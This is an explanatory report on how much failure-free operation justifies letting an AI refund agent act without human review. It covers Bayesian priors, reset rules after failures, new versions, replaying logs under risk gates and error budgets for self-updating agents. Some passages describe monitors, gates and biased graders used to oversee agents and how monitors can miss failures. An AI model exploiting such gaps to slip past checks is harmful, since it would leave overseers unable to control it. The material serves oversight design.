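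The shop would face the same problem. If it is 90% confident beforehand that the system meets its goal and considers failure rates down to 0.001% possible, one failure raises the requirement from 83 trials to 764. If it considers nothing below 0.01% possible, the requirement after one failure is 539. Under a uniform prior, one failure raises it only from 298 to 472. The shop can promote the system early if there are no failures, but one failure can add hundreds of trials, and the exact number depends on a lower limit for the failure rate that the shop can hardly measure.

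### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

A prior that is least favourable for one question may be too optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues used the worst-case prior for the average failure rate to calculate confidence in an upper limit, and the worst-case prior for that confidence to calculate the average failure rate. Both results were too favourable. The shop therefore needs a different worst-case prior for predictions about future operation.

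Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive such priors for the chance that software will handle its next demands without failing. They also consider three claims that each need 4,602 failure-free demands under a uniform prior. When they keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assume the worst within each range, the same claims need between about 39,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands. Most of the apparent strength of the original evidence therefore came from the uniform prior's smooth shape, which few assessors could justify.

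Their 2026 study of operational data looks at records that lack detail. A self-driving car's monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log has no failures, this distinction doesn't affect the result. After one failure, leaving out its type can make the car look much better than it should, even though the omission may seem cautious. Suppose the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never fails in one of these two ways. If the log gives the failure's type, the worst-case confidence drops to zero, and further operation without failures cannot restore it. If the log omits the type, the calculation wrongly implies that further operation without failures would be enough. The shop should therefore record whether a failure was a wrong amount or a skipped identity check, even though both count as one failure.

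*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to evidence from different conditions. In its example, a car tested in winter will now drive in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence in the car is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and further winter driving adds little. The shop could also use this method to borrow evidence between action classes more carefully, but it would need grounds to believe that the new class is no harder than the old one, and it has none for moving from small refunds to large refunds or deletions.

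Until recently, researchers often had to solve each new combination of beliefs separately. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints*, give a general procedure. If the assessor states a probability for each of several separate ranges, the procedure needs to search only priors with one point in each range, and a computer can find the worst positions for those points by repeated approximation. This makes it easier to add beliefs when the first ones are too weak to be useful. In the 2018 model of similar systems, for example, an assessor who stated only one belief about the development process could learn nothing from earlier products, however many there were.

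### Whether a strong prior assumes the conclusion

The obvious objection to the 69 million miles is that the assessor has assumed most of the conclusion before the test. Someone who is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than required is already at least 90% confident that it is safe enough. The road test only raises that confidence from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would not need a test.

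Suppose the shop tests 100 agents, of which 90 fail 0.1% of the time and ten fail just over 1% of the time. If it requires 83 clean refunds, about 83 of the good agents and four of the bad ones will pass. About one promoted agent in twenty is then bad, which matches the 95% probability that a promoted agent is good. But each bad agent had a 43% chance of passing, far above the 5% that the classical test allows. If the shop was too optimistic and only half the agents are good, nearly a third of those it promotes will be bad.

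Defenders of priors reply that the classical test controls this risk by ignoring relevant evidence, which can lead it to reject good agents. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% passes the 83-trial test 92% of the time but the 299-trial test only 74% of the time. Those pass rates would be the same even if the shop had excellent reasons to expect the agent to be good. People also use background knowledge already, since nobody would test a car on public roads without some confidence that it was safe. Writing that confidence down as a prior at least lets others examine it.

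Conservative Bayesian inference answers only part of the objection, because it prevents the shape of a curve from adding unjustified optimism but accepts the stated 90% as given. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that number on history, by asking what share of similar systems with similar evidence later proved as good as expected. Nuclear engineers may have such records, but a shop with its first refund agent does not, and the agent's supplier has a commercial interest in a high number.

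The shop should therefore have someone with no stake in the promotion write down the prior and the evidence for it before counting starts. It should also report the required number of trials at several levels of confidence. For small refunds, it can use the classical test, because a 90% prior would save only 216 trials, or about a day. For account deletions, the same prior would save seven months, so the shop would be much more tempted to rely on it, despite having far less evidence to support it.

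## How much of the old record counts after a failure, a fix or a new version

When the agent gets a refund wrong or its supplier releases a new version, the shop has to decide how many of the earlier trials still count. A common rule after a failure is to reset the count to zero, so the shop promotes the agent only after an unbroken run of successful trials.

### Resetting the count to zero

The rule is less strict than it looks, because an error clears both the earlier successes and the error itself from the record. The agent can then try again on the same terms, so with unlimited attempts, any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually have a long enough lucky run.

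The average wait for that run is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the success rate and *A*(*N*) the average number of trials an agent needs to produce *N* clean ones in a row. The agent has to produce *N* − 1 in a row and then take one more trial. With probability 1 − *q* that trial fails and everything starts again:

*A*(*N*) = *A*(*N* − 1) + 1 + (1 − *q*) × *A*(*N*)

Starting from *A*(0) = 0, this works out to

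*A*(*N*) = (1 − *q*ᴺ) ÷ ((1 − *q*)*q*ᴺ)

The table applies the formula to a rule of 59 clean trials, which is meant to exclude failure rates of 5% or more.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing one 59-trial test | Average trials until promotion, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 69 |
| 2% | 30% | 115 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 392 |
| 10% | 0.2% | about 5,000 |

The single test would stop an agent with a 10% failure rate 99.8% of the time. If the count restarts after each failure, the same agent is certain to be promoted eventually. An agent with a 5% failure rate has a 19% chance of promotion by trial 118, which is twice the length of the planned test.

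The delay offers less protection when trials arrive faster. Large refunds come in at ten a day, so 5,000 of them take 500 days, and someone would probably notice the errors before then. Small refunds reach 5,000 in 25 days. Under the shop's rule of 299 clean trials in a row, an agent at the 1% limit would pass after an average of 1,919 small refunds, which takes less than ten days. An agent that fails 2% of the time would need about 21,000 on average, or three and a half months.

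The betting score described earlier does not have this flaw, because a failure cuts the score to a tenth of its value and the same record continues. A team that prefers to count failure-free trials needs a rule that makes the next test longer after a failure.

### A reactor's protection system

In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) derived stopping rules for testing software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility had volunteered to show the regulator that the software would fail on at most one demand in 1,000. A demand is a set of sensor readings that calls for a shutdown. The target was modest because the reactor had other defences if the software failed, including a simple backup system that used no software. The utility also had a simulator that could generate realistic demands,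 and everyone accepted that each response could be judged correctly.

For 99% confidence, a uniform prior requires 4,602 clean demands and the classical formula 4,603. The utility's plan was to run 5,000.

The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so after a failure engineers would have to find and remove the fault before testing again. Some of those involved proposed treating the repaired software as completely new and repeating the same test. They thought this was conservative because the software got no credit for the demands it had handled before the failure.

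Littlewood and Wright show that resetting the record after a failure can be too lenient. A failure on the fifth demand suggests that the developers worked badly or that the system is too complicated, and a reset discards this evidence. They argue that some of it should still count even if the utility scrapped the system and started again, because the same team would be attempting the same difficult task.

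An alternative rule keeps every demand and every failure in one record. It starts from a uniform prior, updates it with that record, and requires a 99% probability that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The result depends only on the number of demands and the number of failures, so both sides can agree before the test starts on a table of how many demands are required for each number of failures.

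| Failures so far | Total demands needed | Demands added by the latest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | |
| 1 | 6,635 | 2,033 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 1,767 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 1,639 |
| 4 | 11,600 | 1,559 |
| 5 | 13,104 | 1,504 |
| 6 | 14,566 | 1,462 |
| 7 | 15,995 | 1,429 |
| 8 | 17,397 | 1,402 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 1,381 |

The length of the next test is the total, 6,635 demands, minus those already run. If the software fails on demand 1,000, the repaired version has to handle 5,635 more without a failure. A failure on the first demand makes the next test 6,634 demands long, and a failure on the last planned demand makes it 2,033. The next test is as long as the original 4,602 if the failure comes on demand 2,033. Compared with this rule, a reset requires too little testing after an earlier failure and too much after a later one.

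The paper's worked example misprints the length of the test after the first failure. That failure comes on demand 1,200, so the length should be 6,635 − 1,200 = 5,435, not 5,335. The rest of the example is right. A second failure 2,500 demands later brings the total to 3,700, so the third test needs 8,402 − 3,700 = 4,702 demands.

Engineers sometimes run a test in batches, for example with all the pipe breaks together. They then have to run every planned demand before they apply the table, because no single batch represents the normal mix of demands and the position of a failure in the sequence is not informative. The same applies to a developer who tests a refund agent on one type of complaint at a time.

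For the shop's small refunds, the fixed-size tests require 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. If the shop keeps the old record after a first failure, it needs 423 more clean trials when the failure is on the 50th refund and 223 when it is on the 250th. Starting over requires 299 clean trials, so the two options break even when the failure is on trial 174.

This rule is far better than a reset at stopping bad agents. With a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the required totals are 59, 93, 124 and so on, and an agent that fails 10% of the time has only about one chance in 400 of ever being promoted, because its failures accumulate roughly twice as fast as the number allowed. The rule is weaker against an agent exactly at the limit, which eventually passes because extending the test after each failure amounts to the repeated checks examined earlier. Littlewood and Wright's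 99% is a posterior probability, which does not limit the risk of promoting such an agent.

### When the target is a forecast

Littlewood and Wright also derive a rule they prefer, which requires a stated probability that the system will handle a set number of future demands without failing. Being 99% sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher, and a regulator mainly wants to know how likely the system is to get through a period of operation without a failure.

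To compare the two rules, the paper requires a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands, which a failure-free record also meets after 4,602 demands. One failure raises the total to 9,229 demands, and two raise it to 13,855. Even if the first failure comes on demand 4,602, the next test takes 4,627 demands, slightly more than the original. A requirement about the next 1,000 demands is stricter still, with a total of 9,681 after one failure.

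The first failure roughly doubles the number of trials an agent needs to meet a fixed limit on its forecast failure rate. With a uniform prior and *r* failures in *n* trials, the chance that the next trial fails is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The first failure doubles the numerator, so the denominator must double to keep the forecast the same. If the shop required a forecast of at most one wrong refund in 300, the agent would need 298 trials with no failures, or 598 with one. If the failure came on trial 298, the agent would still have to complete 300 more without another failure.

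Under this rule, a failure at any point sets the agent back further than a reset would. Littlewood and Wright count that as an advantage for safety-critical systems, and it fits account deletions, where the shop wants to know whether any customer will lose an account by mistake. It seems excessive for $50 refunds, because even a good agent will sometimes make errors.

### What a repair is worth

Both of Littlewood and Wright's rules assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is pessimistic if the engineers removed a fault, but nobody knows how much that fault contributed to the failure rate. The small amount of evidence Littlewood and Wright cite suggests that the contributions of individual software faults vary by several orders of magnitude and can be very small. Fixing one of an agent's fifty rare ways of failing hardly improves it.

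The same assumption is too optimistic if the repair introduces a new fault, which could be worse than the old one. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model leaves out this possibility, and they do not try to solve the problem.

The omission matters more for an agent built on a language model. Correcting one calculation in an ordinary program usually changes one part of it, but adding a sentence about delivery charges to an agent's instructions may change how it reads every complaint. The instruction to write more briefly made Claude Code slightly worse in 2026, despite having passed weeks of internal tests.

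After a repair, the shop should keep the failures in the record because they are evidence about the kind of system it bought. It should keep the clean trials only if it has reason to believe that the repaired agent is no worse than the old one.

### Discarding the record or keeping it

A new version raises the same question on a larger scale. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, past operation counts as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) call this too "Draconian" in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. Small changes can ruin a system but seldom do, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so.

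The shop can discard the old record for small refunds without much delay, since 299 new trials take a day and a half. If it discards the record for account deletions, it may never be able to promote the agent. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, each version handles only about 90 deletions and never reaches the 299 needed.

The opposite approach is to keep the whole record and use the posterior for the old version as the prior for the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can be too optimistic even when the new version is certainly no worse than the old one.

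Suppose the shop thinks there is a 90% chance that the old version fails on 0.1% of refunds and a 10% chance that it fails on 10%. If the new version has the same failure rate as the old, 100 clean trials practically rule out the 10% rate, and the forecast for the next refund is a 0.10% chance of failure. Now suppose the supplier has improved the agent so that an old rate of 10% becomes 1%, while an old rate of 0.1% stays the same. An agent that fails 1% of the time gets through 100 trials without a failure 37% of the time, so clean trials no longer practically rule out the worse rate. After 100 of them, the forecast is a 0.14% chance of failure, higher than before even though the new version is never worse than the old.

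In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's average failure rate is about one in 1,000, and the new system is certainly no worse. After 100,000 tests of the new system without a failure, its worst-case average failure rate is 2.6 in 100,000, about three times the figure from using the old system's distribution as the prior.

An assessor can rarely be certain that a new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues also consider an assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the worst-case forecast is an 11% chance of failure, because the new system might fail every time. Ten clean trials reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. It never falls below 0.1%, because the assessor has not claimed a lower failure rate than that for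 the old system. The shop should give even a trusted update a short test, since a few trials are enough to catch a broken version.

Regulators already rely on claims of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a change to leave safety "globally at least equivalent". Littlewood and colleagues note that nobody seemed to have formally worked out what such claims imply for reliability.

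### When more old evidence demands more new testing

Most of this theory comes from researchers at City, University of London and their colleagues. In their study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues ask what happens when a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality receives a new version of its software. Those miles had raised the assessor's confidence that the old version was safe enough from 90% to 95%. How far the new version must drive to reach the same confidence depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse:

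- if certain, no further miles
- if 99% sure, about 19 million miles
- if 80% sure, about 170 million miles

If assessors are 80% confident that the new version is an improvement, it has to drive more than twice as far as the old one did, even though the old one's clean record also counts.

The same formula gives odder results when the old record is long. In the table, the shop was 90% confident that the old version met a goal of a 0.1% failure rate. The shop will tolerate a 1% rate, assumes the rate can't be below 0.001%, and wants to be 95% sure that the new version is good enough.

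| Clean trials of the old version | New clean trials needed if 99% sure that the new version is no worse | If 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 232 |
| 83 | 24 | 218 |
| 300 | 0 | 223 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 297 |
| 2,000 | 49 | 406 |
| 5,000 | 377 | 735 |

A longer old record at first reduces the number of new trials needed, but beyond a certain length it increases that number. With 5,000 clean refunds on the old record and 99% confidence in the update, the shop would need 377 new clean trials, more than the 299 that the classical test requires from an agent with no history. Salako and colleagues also find, under several versions of the assumptions, that as the old record grows, the number of new trials needed falls, sometimes to zero, and then rises without limit.

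This happens because an assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse has not specified when the remaining 1% applies. Conservative Bayesian inference makes the least favourable assumption, assigning the whole 1% to the case in which the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is just too bad to promote. A nearly perfect old version would produce a long clean record, so this case gains weight as the record grows, until it outweighs the others.

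Zhao and colleagues say it may be unwise to avoid the problem by ignoring the old record and testing the new version alone, because that discards knowledge. They add that comparing the calculations with and without the old record can be informative. They also point out that the old version benefited from strong prior confidence in its design, whereas the assessor claims only that the new one is probably no worse.

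### Improvements that hold whatever the old failure rate was

The paradox disappears if the assessor can defend a slightly stronger claim, that the new version is no worse than the old one with probability *φ* whatever the old version's true failure rate. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) makes this assumption and calls it unconditional improvement. More failure-free operation of the old version then always increases confidence in the new one, because doubt about the update can no longer be concentrated in the case where the old version was excellent.

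They also calculate that as the old version's clean record grows without end, the worst-case confidence in the new version approaches the value that the earlier formula gives for a single system, with *φ* in place of the prior confidence *θ*. A very long old record can justify a strong prior for the new version, but no stronger than the shop's confidence in the update. If that confidence is 99%, the new version needs no trials of its own. At 90% it needs 83, and at 80% it needs 173. The result is meant for cases where the assessor trusts the update more than they initially trusted either version to meet its goal.

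Whether the stronger claim holds depends on the kind of change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues contrast two situations. In the first, engineers add a safeguard to an existing system or remove a known weakness, and an analysis of both designs shows that the new one should be safer. If the shop leaves its agent unchanged and adds a check that blocks duplicate payments, the refunds that still go wrong are a subset of those that went wrong before, however good or bad the agent was. Some doubt remains because the check could contain a bug.

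In the other situation, the new system is a replacement built by better methods, such as a new language model with higher test scores. Experience may show that systems of the new kind usually beat those of the old kind, but this particular old system may have been unusually good. The shop therefore cannot claim unconditional improvement, and the results in the table apply, including the rise in required trials at the bottom.

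For either kind of change, the number *φ* should come from history. Salako and colleagues suggest asking how often a fix has made things worse in systems of similar complexity with similar approval procedures. They warn against trying several forms of the claim and keeping the one with the most favourable answer. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers behind this work concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation still depends heavily on confidence before it.

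Improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a neural network that drove and a separate monitor that could brake. They saved versions of the network at several stages of training, had each version drive the same routes until it crashed or arrived, and then replayed the crashes with the monitor switched on. As the network improved, the monitor sometimes prevented a smaller share of its crashes, because those that remained were of kinds the monitor could not handle. Further training could even make the car less safe while making the network safer. The simulation was simple and does not show how often this happens in practice, but a shop that relies on a payment check should test a new model together with the check. A better model may stop proposing absurd amounts,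 which the check blocks, but still propose plausible refunds to the wrong people, which the check may miss.

### Replaying the old log

The methods so far treat the old record as a count. With a detailed log, the shop can also go through the record and ask what the changed agent would have done. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this is valid. Its main case is a gate, a rule that allows or blocks each action based on its risk score.

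The method replays each logged episode up to the point where the new rule would first have acted differently, and sorts the episodes into three groups. If the new rule never acts differently, the logged outcome stands. If the new rule would have ended the episode, the organisation uses a value for stopping that it set in advance, and adds any harm that had already happened. If the agent would have continued differently, for instance by trying again after a refusal, the log doesn't show what would have happened next, so the organisation needs similar logged cases, a worst-case estimate, or a fresh run from a saved copy of the situation.

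An experiment with 7,200 logged episodes of an agent that typed computer commands shows how much this last group matters. The researchers considered two gates that refuse risky commands but let the agent try again. They would approve a gate only if the agent completed enough tasks and caused harm, meaning it broke a written policy, in at most 25% of episodes.

| | First gate | Second gate |
|---|---|---|
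| Episodes in which the gate blocks something | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, with reruns of the blocked episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case. The reruns led to the same decisions as the live runs and used half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to settle both cases. The shortcut of treating every refusal as the end of the episode would have been misleading, because it gives the first gate a harm rate of 24.45%, which at face value is just low enough.

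The limit on harm that can be certified also depends on how detailed the log is. In a separate set of 300 episodes, if the log showed when each harmful action happened, the researchers could certify that a gate that ends the episode would keep harm below 6.4%. If the log showed only whether harm had happened, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%, because the harm might have come before the gate ended the episode.

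The old log was far less useful for a new model. When the researchers gave a new model the logged inputs, it reproduced none of 99 episodes, while the original model reproduced all of them, so every episode would have to be run again from the start. The shop can reuse an old complaint that arrived in a single message, because its clerks have already established the correct refund and the shop can check the new version's answer against it. If the agent normally asks the customer questions, the old replies may no longer fit the new version's questions.

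*AGENT-RISK* also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not react to the change before it takes effect. When the researchers told the agent about the gate in its instructions, it gave up more often than they had predicted from the old log. They tested only models from one family, in a command-line sandbox and a simulated airline, and none of the agents was trying to evade oversight.

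### An error budget that does not restart

Each new version also brings a new chance of false promotion. Suppose the shop discards the old record every time and requires each version to pass 299 trials without a failure. If ten versions in a row each have a true failure rate of exactly 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes. The risk accumulates just as it does when the shop resets the counter and retests the same version.

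The problem is worst for agents that rewrite their own instructions or memory, since they can propose a new version every hour. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, divides one error budget among all the versions ever tested. Version number *j* receives a share proportional to 1/*j*². With a total budget of 5%, the first version gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%, and the shares never total more than 5%, however many versions are tested. The numbering continues after a rejection or a return to an earlier version, so neither resets the budget.

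With these shares, the shop's clean-record test requires 348 trials for the first version, 486 for the second, 668 for the fifth and 806 for the tenth. The requirement grows slowly enough that even the tenth version of the refund agent would need only four days of small refunds.

Lonkar's procedure freezes each version before its test and uses only fresh tasks that played no part in building it. The new version must be clearly better than the current one on at least one chosen measure, and it must not fall too far below a fixed reference version on other protected measures. The fixed reference prevents slow decline. If the shop compared each update only with the one before and accepted an increase of up to 0.1 percentage points in the failure rate, ten updates could raise the rate from 0.5% to 1.5% even if every update passed its test. When an organisation replaces the reference, Lonkar requires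 a separate test of the new reference against the old and adds up the permitted losses.

Lonkar also compares the automatic grader's scores with those of a trusted procedure on a separate sample, since the grader may favour a new version, perhaps because its answers sound more confident. In a simulation where the grader strongly overrated new versions, at least one harmful update passed in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten updates without the comparison, and in none with it. A milder bias caused no false acceptances either way, because it was too small to lift a harmful update over the threshold.

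All of this evidence is simulated, and the general-purpose bounds that Lonkar uses are too wide for rare failures. With 5,000 trials, the margin of error for the first version is 4.4 percentage points even before the allowance for the grader, which is too large to check a 1% limit. The shop can adopt the numbering and the fixed reference, but it should use the exact test for failures.

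## Setting the required evidence by the consequences of an error

Most of the examples so far have used a tolerated failure rate of 1%, whatever the agent was doing. A wrong $1,000 refund does more harm than a wrong $50 refund, so the two classes need different limits. The shop can calculate both limits from the cost of a review and the cost of an error.

### The break-even failure rate

Suppose that a clerk's two-minute review costs the shop $2 (an illustrative figure). Promotion saves $2 on every action but lets through the errors that the clerk would have caught. If the agent's failure rate is *p* and each error does harm *H*, the average loss per unreviewed action is *p* × *H*. With a review cost of *c*, promotion pays when

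*p* × *H* < *c*, or *p* < *c* ÷ *H*

For small refunds, the break-even rate is 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. For large refunds, counting each error at the full $1,000, it is 0.2%.

The 1% limit used earlier would be right for small refunds if an error did $200 of harm. That much harm is plausible because the shop's definition of failure includes skipped identity checks and false statements to customers, which can cost more than the refund. The estimate of harm should include customers' losses as well as the shop's.

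The formula assumes that the clerk catches every error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a proposal for testing software that reads financial documents, also counts the errors that reviewers miss. If the clerk misses a share *m* of the errors, the break-even rate rises to *c* ÷ ((1 − *m*) × *H*). For small refunds, a clerk who misses a fifth of the errors raises the break-even rate from 4% to 5%. A clerk as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, would raise it to 29%. Such a review is hardly worth $2, as the formula implies, but an agent that gets 29% of refunds wrong still performs badly. The shop should try to improve the review before deciding to drop it.

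*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works out when reviewing only some actions is cheaper than reviewing all or none. If each error causes harm separately, the cheapest policy is to review everything when the expected harm per action exceeds the review cost, and nothing otherwise. If errors spread through later actions that nobody reviews, each unreviewed action makes the others more dangerous, and reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. In one example, the expected harm of an isolated action is a third of the review cost, yet the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. Refunds on separate orders hardly affect each other, so the shop can use the all-or-nothing rule. An agent that edits records used by other agents may need partial review.

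An average harm can also hide a rare but serious kind of error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore sets separate limits for critical errors, which a good overall score cannot offset. In its invented example, the system with the better overall score is not allowed to process documents automatically, because the upper bound on how often it confuses incoming and outgoing payments is too high. The shop could similarly allow errors of any kind in up to 4% of small refunds but set a lower limit for skipped identity checks. If paying an impostor does $500 of harm in total, that limit is 0.4%. Showing at 95% confidence that the system meets it takes 748 clean trials, or just under four days of small refunds.

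### From a failure rate to a number of trials

The shop doesn't know the agent's failure rate, so it must choose an estimate to compare with the break-even rate. The expected-loss rule uses the forecast, which under a uniform prior is 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean trials, so the agent qualifies when *n* reaches *H* ÷ *c* − 2. The stricter rule uses the 95% upper bound given by the formula for a clean record.

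| | Refunds of up to $50 | Refunds of up to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even failure rate | 4% | 0.2% |
| Clean trials under the expected-loss rule | 23 | 498 |
| Clean trials for a 95% upper bound | 74 | 1,497 |
| Time to collect the larger number | Under half a day | About five months |

Under both rules, the required evidence rises almost in proportion to the harm an error would do. An error that costs 20 times as much must be 20 times rarer, and showing that it is takes about 20 times as many trials. An agent that gets one large refund in 200 wrong makes too many errors, but it would still have a 69% chance of completing 74 trials without one.

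The second rule needs about three times as many trials as the first because the upper bound is about 3/*n* while the forecast is about 1/*n*. After 23 clean small refunds, the uniform prior still gives a 38% chance that the true failure rate is above 4%. The expected-loss rule allows this risk because the savings from good agents balance the losses from bad ones. The upper bound protects the shop against a bad agent that was lucky, but it also rejects more good agents.

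| True failure rate | Average result per small refund after promotion | Chance of 23 clean trials | Chance of 74 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.50 saved | 79% | 48% |
| 2% | $1 saved | 63% | 22% |
| 4% | Break-even | 39% | 4.9% |
| 8% | $2 lost | 15% | 0.2% |

Promoting an agent just above 4% does almost no net harm, so a 5% limit on the chance of that mistake is cautious. The expected-loss rule also has a weakness, because it depends on the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, 12 clean small refunds would be enough, but with the sceptical prior used earlier, the shop would need 40. The upper bound doesn't depend on the shop's prior beliefs, so it is easier to defend to people who don't share them.

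### The value of waiting

The expected-loss rule tests only whether promotion is worthwhile now and leaves out what the shop could learn by reviewing for a little longer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) compares acting now with learning more first, for a robot that has diagnosed a fault and can either repair it at once or ask a person first. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 units for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If they are right 80% of the time, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If a question added ten units of loss instead of three, asking would never be the better choice. The paper traces the threshold for asking to the value of information, a concept from the decision theorist Ronald Howard.

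A further trial, like a question to the reviewer, gives the shop information before it decides whether to promote the agent. After 23 clean small refunds, the forecast failure rate is 4%, so immediate promotion has an expected saving of zero. Suppose the permission would last until the agent had handled 6,000 small refunds, which takes about a month, and the shop first reviews 24 more. Those reviews cost $48 but prevent an average of $48 in errors, assuming the clerk catches them all. There is an even chance that all 24 are clean. The forecast then falls to 1/49, or about 2%, and promotion saves an average of 98 cents on each of the remaining 5,953 refunds, or about $5,800 in total. If any of the 24 is wrong, the shop can continue its reviews. Waiting is therefore worth about $2,900 on average.

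If one failure means the shop reviews every refund for the rest of the month, promoting the agent is most profitable after 47 clean trials. For large refunds, with a year's 3,650 refunds at stake, it is most profitable after about 880. Both numbers lie between those for the expected-loss rule and the 95% upper bound. A shop that could try again after a failure would have reason to wait longer, because a failure would no longer end its chance of saving money. A shop with less future work for the agent should wait less, because it has fewer refunds on which to recover the cost of the extra reviews.

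### A lower failure rate or more confidence

A shop that worries about large refunds might keep the 4% limit and demand more confidence that the system meets it. As with the earlier tests, this takes far fewer trials than lowering the limit. Cutting the risk of false promotion by a factor of 20, to 0.25%, takes 147 clean trials, while cutting the tolerated rate by the same factor, to 0.2%, takes 1,497.

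A test's confidence level limits how often an agent above the tolerated error rate passes by luck, while the tolerated rate determines how many errors an acceptable agent may make. An agent that gets 1% of large refunds wrong loses $10 per refund on average, five times the cost of the review, yet it has a 23% chance of passing the 147-trial test. Because that test tolerates a 4% error rate, promoting this agent would not count as an error at any confidence level.

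"Confidence" can refer to whether a particular action is right or to whether the agent's failure rate is below a limit. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), a framework for delegating work to AI agents, requires higher confidence that a particular action is authorised when the action is more severe. If those estimates are accurate, requiring 99.8% confidence that a refund is right means that at most 0.2% of approved refunds are wrong. Raising this requirement therefore lowers the tolerated failure rate. Being 99.8% confident that the agent's failure rate is below 4% is a much weaker guarantee.

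A higher confidence level is the right response when one organisation tests many action classes. As described earlier, an operator with 100 classes can divide the permitted error among them, which multiplies the trials needed for each class by

ln 0.0005 ÷ ln 0.05 = 7.60 ÷ 3.00 ≈ 2.5

The multiplier is about 2.5 at any tolerated rate. For ten classes it is 1.8, and for 1,000 it is 3.3.

The tests need not have equal shares of the allowed error. Suppose the shop tests small and large refunds and wants at most a 5% chance of any false promotion. If it allots 2.5% to each, it needs 91 clean small refunds and 1,843 clean large ones. If it allots 1% to small refunds and 4% to large ones, it needs 113 and 1,608. The shop waits less than three hours for the 22 extra small refunds and saves more than three weeks of waiting for large ones. It must choose the shares before it sees the results. *Human-Centred,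 Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* also suggests Holm's method, which, like the shared error limits described earlier, relaxes the requirement for the remaining tests after each success.

Correcting for multiple tests matters most when a single false promotion would be serious. An operator with 100 low-risk classes may reasonably accept a few false promotions, provided it states that the 5% risk applies to each class and not to the whole set.

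### Tiers for coding agents

Many organisations will prefer a few tiers to a separate calculation for every class. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) gives each of an agent's skills one of four levels: the agent drafts but never acts, acts after approval, acts with occasional checks, or acts freely with a later audit. A sales agent could assess potential customers freely but only draft contract terms. Refunds above a threshold, hiring decisions and legal commitments always need approval. The design does not specify how a skill's results should otherwise change its level.

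Taneja and Weber propose tiers with numbers attached. They work for Pheo, which makes and sells the permission software their paper describes. The table lists each tier with the harm at which a $2 review would break even.

| Type of action | Tolerated failure rate | Consecutive clean trials | Average approvals with resets | Break-even harm with a $2 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, tests, reading | 10% | 29 | 202 | $20 |
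| Ordinary shell commands | 5% | 59 | 392 | $40 |
| Business logic, merges, dependencies | 2% | 149 | 965 | $100 |
| No class assigned (illustration) | 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 | $400 |
| Secrets, deployment, deletion and other severe actions | 0% | Never promoted | None | None |

The last tier contains 13 of the 33 action classes. The software applies one threshold to all the classes it can promote, so an operator who wanted these tiers would have to adopt them as its own policy.

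The trial counts follow from the operator's tolerance for failure, as Taneja and Weber say of their thresholds, but someone still has to choose the tolerated rates. The last column shows what those choices imply. A 2% limit on changes to business logic makes sense if an error costs at most 50 times as much as a review. That is only $100 if a review costs $2, and $1,000 if a developer's review costs $20, which is still little for a fault in a payment system.

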